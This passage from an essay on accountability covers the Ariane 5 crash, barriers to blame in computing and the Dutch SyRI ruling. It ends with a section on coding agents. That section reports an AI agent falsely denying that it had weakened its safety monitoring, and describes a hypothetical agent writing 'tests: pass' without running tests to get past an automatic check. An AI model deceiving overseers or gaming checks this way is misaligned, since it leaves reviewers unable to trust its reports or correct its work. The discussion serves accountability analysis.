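The routine calculated a number that depended on horizontal speed. Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed much faster than Ariane 4, so the number grew larger than anyone had expected. When the software tried to convert it to a 16-bit whole number, which can't exceed 32,767, the conversion failed and the unit shut down. The backup unit had failed the same way a fraction of a second earlier. The main computer read the failed unit's diagnostic message as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go, and the rocket began to break apart.

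Engineers had anticipated this kind of error. They had identified seven variables whose conversion could fail but protected only four, to keep the processor's workload below 80 per cent. They believed that the other three were physically limited or had a large safety margin. The Inquiry Board found no evidence that anyone had checked this belief against flight paths, and no justification in the source code for leaving the three unprotected. The project partners had made that choice jointly, "at several contractual levels", and had also agreed to leave Ariane 5's flight path out of the unit's specification.

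The requirement to keep the routine running was more than ten years old. It let earlier rockets restart an interrupted countdown quickly, which happened once, in 1989. Ariane 5 prepared for launch differently and didn't need it. Engineers kept it anyway, apparently because they saw no reason to change software that worked.

### What stage owners would have changed

In *Ariane 5*, Nuseibeh (1997) collects five explanations of the crash and considers all of them valid, though each puts the fault in a different part of the work. The table adds what a named owner might have done.

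| Part of the work | Fault | What an owner might have changed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Analysis | The specification omitted the new flight path and kept a requirement the rocket didn't need | Signed for both choices and given reasons |
| Design | Any software error shut down the unit, and the backup ran the same software | Explained how the backup would help against an error in both copies |
| Implementation | Three risky conversions had no protection | Written the reason beside the code, where a reviewer could dispute it |
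| Testing | Nobody ran the real unit on a simulated Ariane 5 flight | Listed the missing test |
| Management | Nobody from outside the project took part in the reviews | Invited outsiders |

Assigning owners would probably have helped most with the conversions. The Inquiry Board wrote that the volume of documents had hidden the assumption behind the conversions from outside reviewers, though not deliberately. Reviewers could have found and questioned a signed reason more easily if it had been recorded in the right place.

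An owner would have helped less with the shutdown. The Ariane programme usually planned only for random hardware failures, and a backup is a sensible protection against those. An owner who planned the same way would have signed the design in good faith. The unit's supplier could also correctly say that it had followed the specification.

A list of owners would not have settled who was at fault, either. *An analysis of the Ariane 5 flight 501 failure* (1997) traces the real causes to the way engineers captured the requirements of the whole system and to the design and sizing of the on-board computer, rather than to errors in specifying or designing the software. In *The Ariane Flight Failure*, Le Lann considers it inappropriate to blame the software engineers. He also excuses the system engineers, because the method he recommends had only recently emerged.

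Nuseibeh argues that the decision to leave some variables unprotected was right when the engineers made it and became wrong when the requirements changed. Its original owner could therefore have defended it honestly. Whoever reused the software without reconsidering that decision would have more to explain, but a list of six stages may not make anyone responsible for reuse.

The organisations did answer for the failure. The European Space Agency (ESA) had delegated management of the programme to the French space agency, CNES, according to ESA's *Flight 501 failure first information*. The heads of both agencies set up the independent board (ESA, *Ariane 501*, 1996). Garlington's *Critique of "Put it in the contract"* (1997) reports that the board recommended better documentation, more outside reviews, more complete testing and better communication among the companies. These changes were probably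 more useful for preventing another crash than finding a culprit would have been.

### Four barriers to accountability

Nissenbaum described four barriers to accountability for computer systems: many hands, bugs, the computer as scapegoat, and ownership without liability. Cooper and colleagues revised all four for machine learning.

The barrier that best fits Ariane 5 is "many hands". When many people contribute to a system, the visible cause of a failure is often far removed from the decision that led to it. In machine learning, different groups may define the task, choose the data, train the model, select a version and monitor it. They may also start from a model that another company trained, which itself had many contributors. Cooper and colleagues consider it technically difficult, but not impossible, to trace a harm through all these contributions.

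Developers use the second barrier when they call an error a bug and treat bugs as unavoidable. Better tools can change what counts as unavoidable, so an error once excused as bad luck may later count as negligence. But machine learning also lets developers treat more errors as unavoidable. If a model for detecting skin cancer is right 94 per cent of the time, its developers can dismiss each wrong diagnosis as one of the expected 6 per cent. If its accuracy later falls, they can call that a bug too and avoid discussing whether they should have noticed.

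The third barrier is blaming the computer, which Nissenbaum compared to blaming the bullet for a shooting. With learned systems, people can also blame the mathematics. After ProPublica criticised COMPAS, the bail risk score, its maker Northpointe replied that definitions of fairness conflict, although somebody had still chosen which definition the score would meet. Similarly, a city whose benefits model wrongly flags 760 people a year could reply that the model is within its 4 per cent limit, but those people are entitled to ask who set that limit.

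People can also be made scapegoats. Cooper and colleagues describe manufacturers who blame users for misusing a confusing product, and give Tesla's Autopilot as an example. Kroll warns that investigators of accidents with autonomous systems often blame "human error" even when the human had little real control. A stage owner without the time or power to stop a release could be unfairly blamed in the same way.

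Ownership without liability means companies claim strong property rights over their systems while disclaiming responsibility for the harm those systems cause. For example, suppliers cite trade secrets when they turn away independent auditors.

Naming an owner for each stage makes it considerably harder to dismiss errors as inevitable bugs or to blame the computer. If a named official accepted a 6 per cent error rate in writing, nobody can later present that rate as outside human control. Naming owners does little about liability, which depends on contracts and law. Its effect is harder to judge when many people contributed to a failure.

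### Faults that no stage owns

Naming an owner for each stage works well when the fault lies inside one stage, but the Ariane 5 failure fell between two teams' tests. The supplier of the inertial reference unit tested the real unit rigorously, but never on the new flight path. A simulation centre ran many flights on the new path, but with software models in place of the real units. Each team could have completed its own test plan perfectly and still missed the fault, because neither plan included a test of the real unit on the new path.

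Small errors can also add up across firms. Suppose the city hires one company to scan claim forms, another to translate them and a third to extract the figures. Each contract requires 98 per cent of forms to come out right. If the errors are independent, all three steps are right for 0.98³, or 94.1 per cent, of forms. If the city needs 95 per cent, its system fails even though every contractor has met its contract. Only the city can explain why nobody checked the combined accuracy, because it wrote all three contracts.

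Lechterman (2021), in *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance*, distinguishes two versions of the problem. In the first, people failed to record what they contributed. In the second, the chain of contributions is too long or tangled for anyone to separate in practice. Records kept at each stage can solve the first version. In the second, a forum may have every document and still be unable to say how much each person contributed.

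Someone therefore has to be responsible for the whole system, including the handovers within it. Kroll suggests making leaders explicitly responsible for cross-functional teams, which would give them a reason to look for gaps. A leader may not understand every part, but she can order a missing test, which a test engineer at one supplier cannot. Cooper and colleagues recommend thorough audits at each stage, which would help show where a harm began, but on their own such audits could have missed the gap between Ariane 5's two sets of tests.

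They also favour strict liability, under which a company has to compensate victims even if nobody proves fault. The law would place this duty on whoever is best able to prevent the harm. Victims would then no longer bear the losses when responsibility is hard to trace along the chain, and the company would have a reason to make it easier to trace. But strict liability, like other forms of liability, can't replace a forum that asks questions.

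### SyRI: a court without an account

A forum can sometimes act even without a proper account. The Dutch government used SyRI (System Risk Indication) to find possible welfare fraud. The system could combine 16 kinds of data about residents, including their taxes, debts, education and health insurance, and it produced lists of people to investigate. Municipalities used it only in what the state called "problem neighbourhoods", which had high rates of poverty and crime.

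The data protection authority and the Council of State, which advises on legislation, criticised the legal basis for SyRI before it took effect. They doubted that such a large intrusion was proportionate. Both houses of parliament nevertheless passed the legislation without debate.

A coalition of civil society groups and individuals later requested documents under freedom of information law. The ministry released some but withheld others, such as audit reports and privacy assessments, that the coalition needed to judge whether the system was proportionate. The state called SyRI "a simple decision tree" but kept the risk model secret, arguing that it could not protect the benefits system without keeping its methods hidden. In March 2018 the coalition sued.

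In its ruling of 5 February 2020, the court accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim and that the state should use new technology for it. But it held that the state carries a heavier responsibility when the effects of a technology are still unclear. The legislation provided no information about how the risk model worked or was validated, so the court could not verify either. It found that the legislation conflicted with the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights and was therefore not binding. The government did not appeal.

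In Bovens's terms, the state faced consequences even though the information phase had largely failed, because the court counted the missing information against it. Under New York's Local Law 144, by contrast, a missing audit of a hiring tool usually had no consequences.

The court tested the legislation rather than the system, so the public still didn't learn who had chosen the risk indicators or whether they were biased. By the time the court ruled, four municipalities had begun five projects. One project, in Capelle aan den IJssel, found nothing that other methods had missed, and nobody followed up its leads.

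Parliament had the strongest powers and the earliest opportunity, but it asked most of its questions after the lawsuit and the press coverage. Politicians later admitted that they had not recognised the system's significance, and they seem to have regarded it as an administrative tool rather than a political matter. A court could only partly make up for this, because it asked different questions. The coalition asked why the state should have such a system at all, the state replied that it was simple, and the court asked whether the law contained enough safeguards. Wieringa's idea of a networked account fits the case well, since no forum asked all the questions that mattered.

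### Whether records turn accountability into compliance

If the Dutch state had kept a flawless file on SyRI, with a signature at every stage, and had shown it to the court, it might have won. The coalition would still have objected to singling out residents of poor neighbourhoods.

A serious objection to stage-by-stage accountability is that owners who must produce a document at each stage may come to treat producing it as the duty, and a forum may check whether the file is complete instead of whether the decision was right. Lechterman explains why better forms can't fix this. He argues that accountability is mainly a way to verify that people have complied with settled norms, and that it can't supply the norms. Officials who faithfully carry out a genocidal regime's orders, for example, are highly accountable in many respects.

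The norms for AI are often unsettled. Lechterman gives the example of a credit-scoring algorithm designed to widen access to loans. It may do that and reduce defaults, yet still treat some applicants unfairly. People who care most about intentions or results will approve of it, while people who care most about how it treats each person may not. Checking the development record would not resolve their disagreement. Lechterman adds that having many competing standards can make matters worse, because a company can pick the one that burdens it least.

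Who receives the account also matters. Lechterman cites research that found the World Bank remarkably accountable to the governments that authorise it but remarkably unaccountable to the people its decisions affect. A city could likewise have every stage owner report faithfully to the head of benefits while claimants have no one to question.

Lechterman thinks accounts are worth having even when people disagree about norms. They can expose wrongs that nearly everyone condemns, such as violations of basic rights. Accounts also give people something definite to argue about as they write better standards. The SyRI judgment supports him on both points. The court relied on a settled but broad right and turned it into a fairly specific demand for information about a risk model and its validation. The objection is therefore stronger against records than against forums, which, as Kroll points out,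 can work out a norm case by case.

He thinks engineers should learn to notice ethical questions and pass them on, since many are beyond their authority to decide. So the city's policy officer shouldn't decide the 4 per cent limit alone. She can record that the limit is a judgement about how many people with correct claims the city may investigate, and refer the decision to the elected council.

### When AI agents do the work

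Stage owners usually rely on being able to question the colleagues who did the work. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) reports that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, wrote in April 2026 that AI generates 75 per cent of the company's new code and engineers approve it. The paper points out that once an agent's session ends, no colleague remains to ask about the change. An agent's own account isn't a reliable substitute, as OpenAI found when one of its agents falsely denied weakening its safety monitoring.

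*Where Accountability Lives* (Farrag and Saber, 2026) compares how coding-agent companies describe their products in manuals with how they assign responsibility in contract terms. It covers the manuals for four products and 18 policy documents from seven providers. Cursor's terms make the user responsible for evaluating every suggestion, but its manual describes a feature that does the evaluation itself and records the result as an approval. The user would then be responsible for a check that a machine had made.

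In the documents they collected, Farrag and Saber found no description of a record that would show the user had carried out the required check. Such findings are unreliable, since other readers refuted five of the eight claims of absence that Farrag and Saber asked them to test. The study also covers what companies publish, which may differ from what their customers do. But the problem predates AI agents. In an earlier study of code review at Microsoft, only 14 per cent of 570 comments concerned defects, so an approval was already weak evidence that somebody had searched for faults.

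An automatic check can be weaker still. Romanchuk and Bondar describe a hypothetical program that accepts an agent's work if its output contains the words "tests: pass". The agent could write those words whether or not it had run any tests, and the resulting approval would look the same in the log as one from an engineer who ran them.

Developers differ widely in how much code they check. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) includes an account from one developer who says he reviews every line and is responsible for how the code runs, and another from a developer who says he doesn't read much code anymore.

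*Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) proposes tying every AI output to the human who authorised its use and leaving the final decision to human reviewers, so that a forum would always have a named person to question. It concedes that liability is hard to assign if the reviewer trusted a confident but misleading report from an AI. *(No) Separation of Concerns* (2026) argues that a reviewer can approve a change without controlling it, and warns that written instructions to an agent record what a team intends but don't enforce it. It suggests limiting changes to a size that one person can read and requiring a second reviewer for sensitive ones. These measures would slow teams down, but without them the named reviewer could easily become a scapegoat.

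The name must also be attached to the right system. Azarang sets four conditions for a justified release. The released software must be the software the team evaluated. It must use the same model, instructions, tools and settings. The evidence must come from that combination, not an earlier one. Someone with the authority to approve the release must have approved it after seeing the evidence.

Azarang then surveyed the documentation of 47 platforms that companies use to release software and AI systems. By default, 21 record who approved a release and when, but he found none that records a hash of the whole combination by default. Sixteen of the 27 AI platforms assign a version number instead, but a version number can later point to something else. A forum may therefore learn who approved a release without being able to prove what that person approved. Software could at least compare the times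 of the approval and the test, but he found no platform that does, and the comparison wouldn't show whether the approver had thought about the results.

Suppose an agent adds a new input to the city's benefits model after release, and the data engineer approves it along with thirty other changes. The agent may have written a persuasive reason in the diary that the engineer never read. The city's change plan requires the policy officer to approve new inputs, so an auditor can first check whether she did. If she didn't, the auditor can ask who gave the agent permission to add inputs without her. That person made one decision and had time to consider it, so they can reasonably be expected to explain it.
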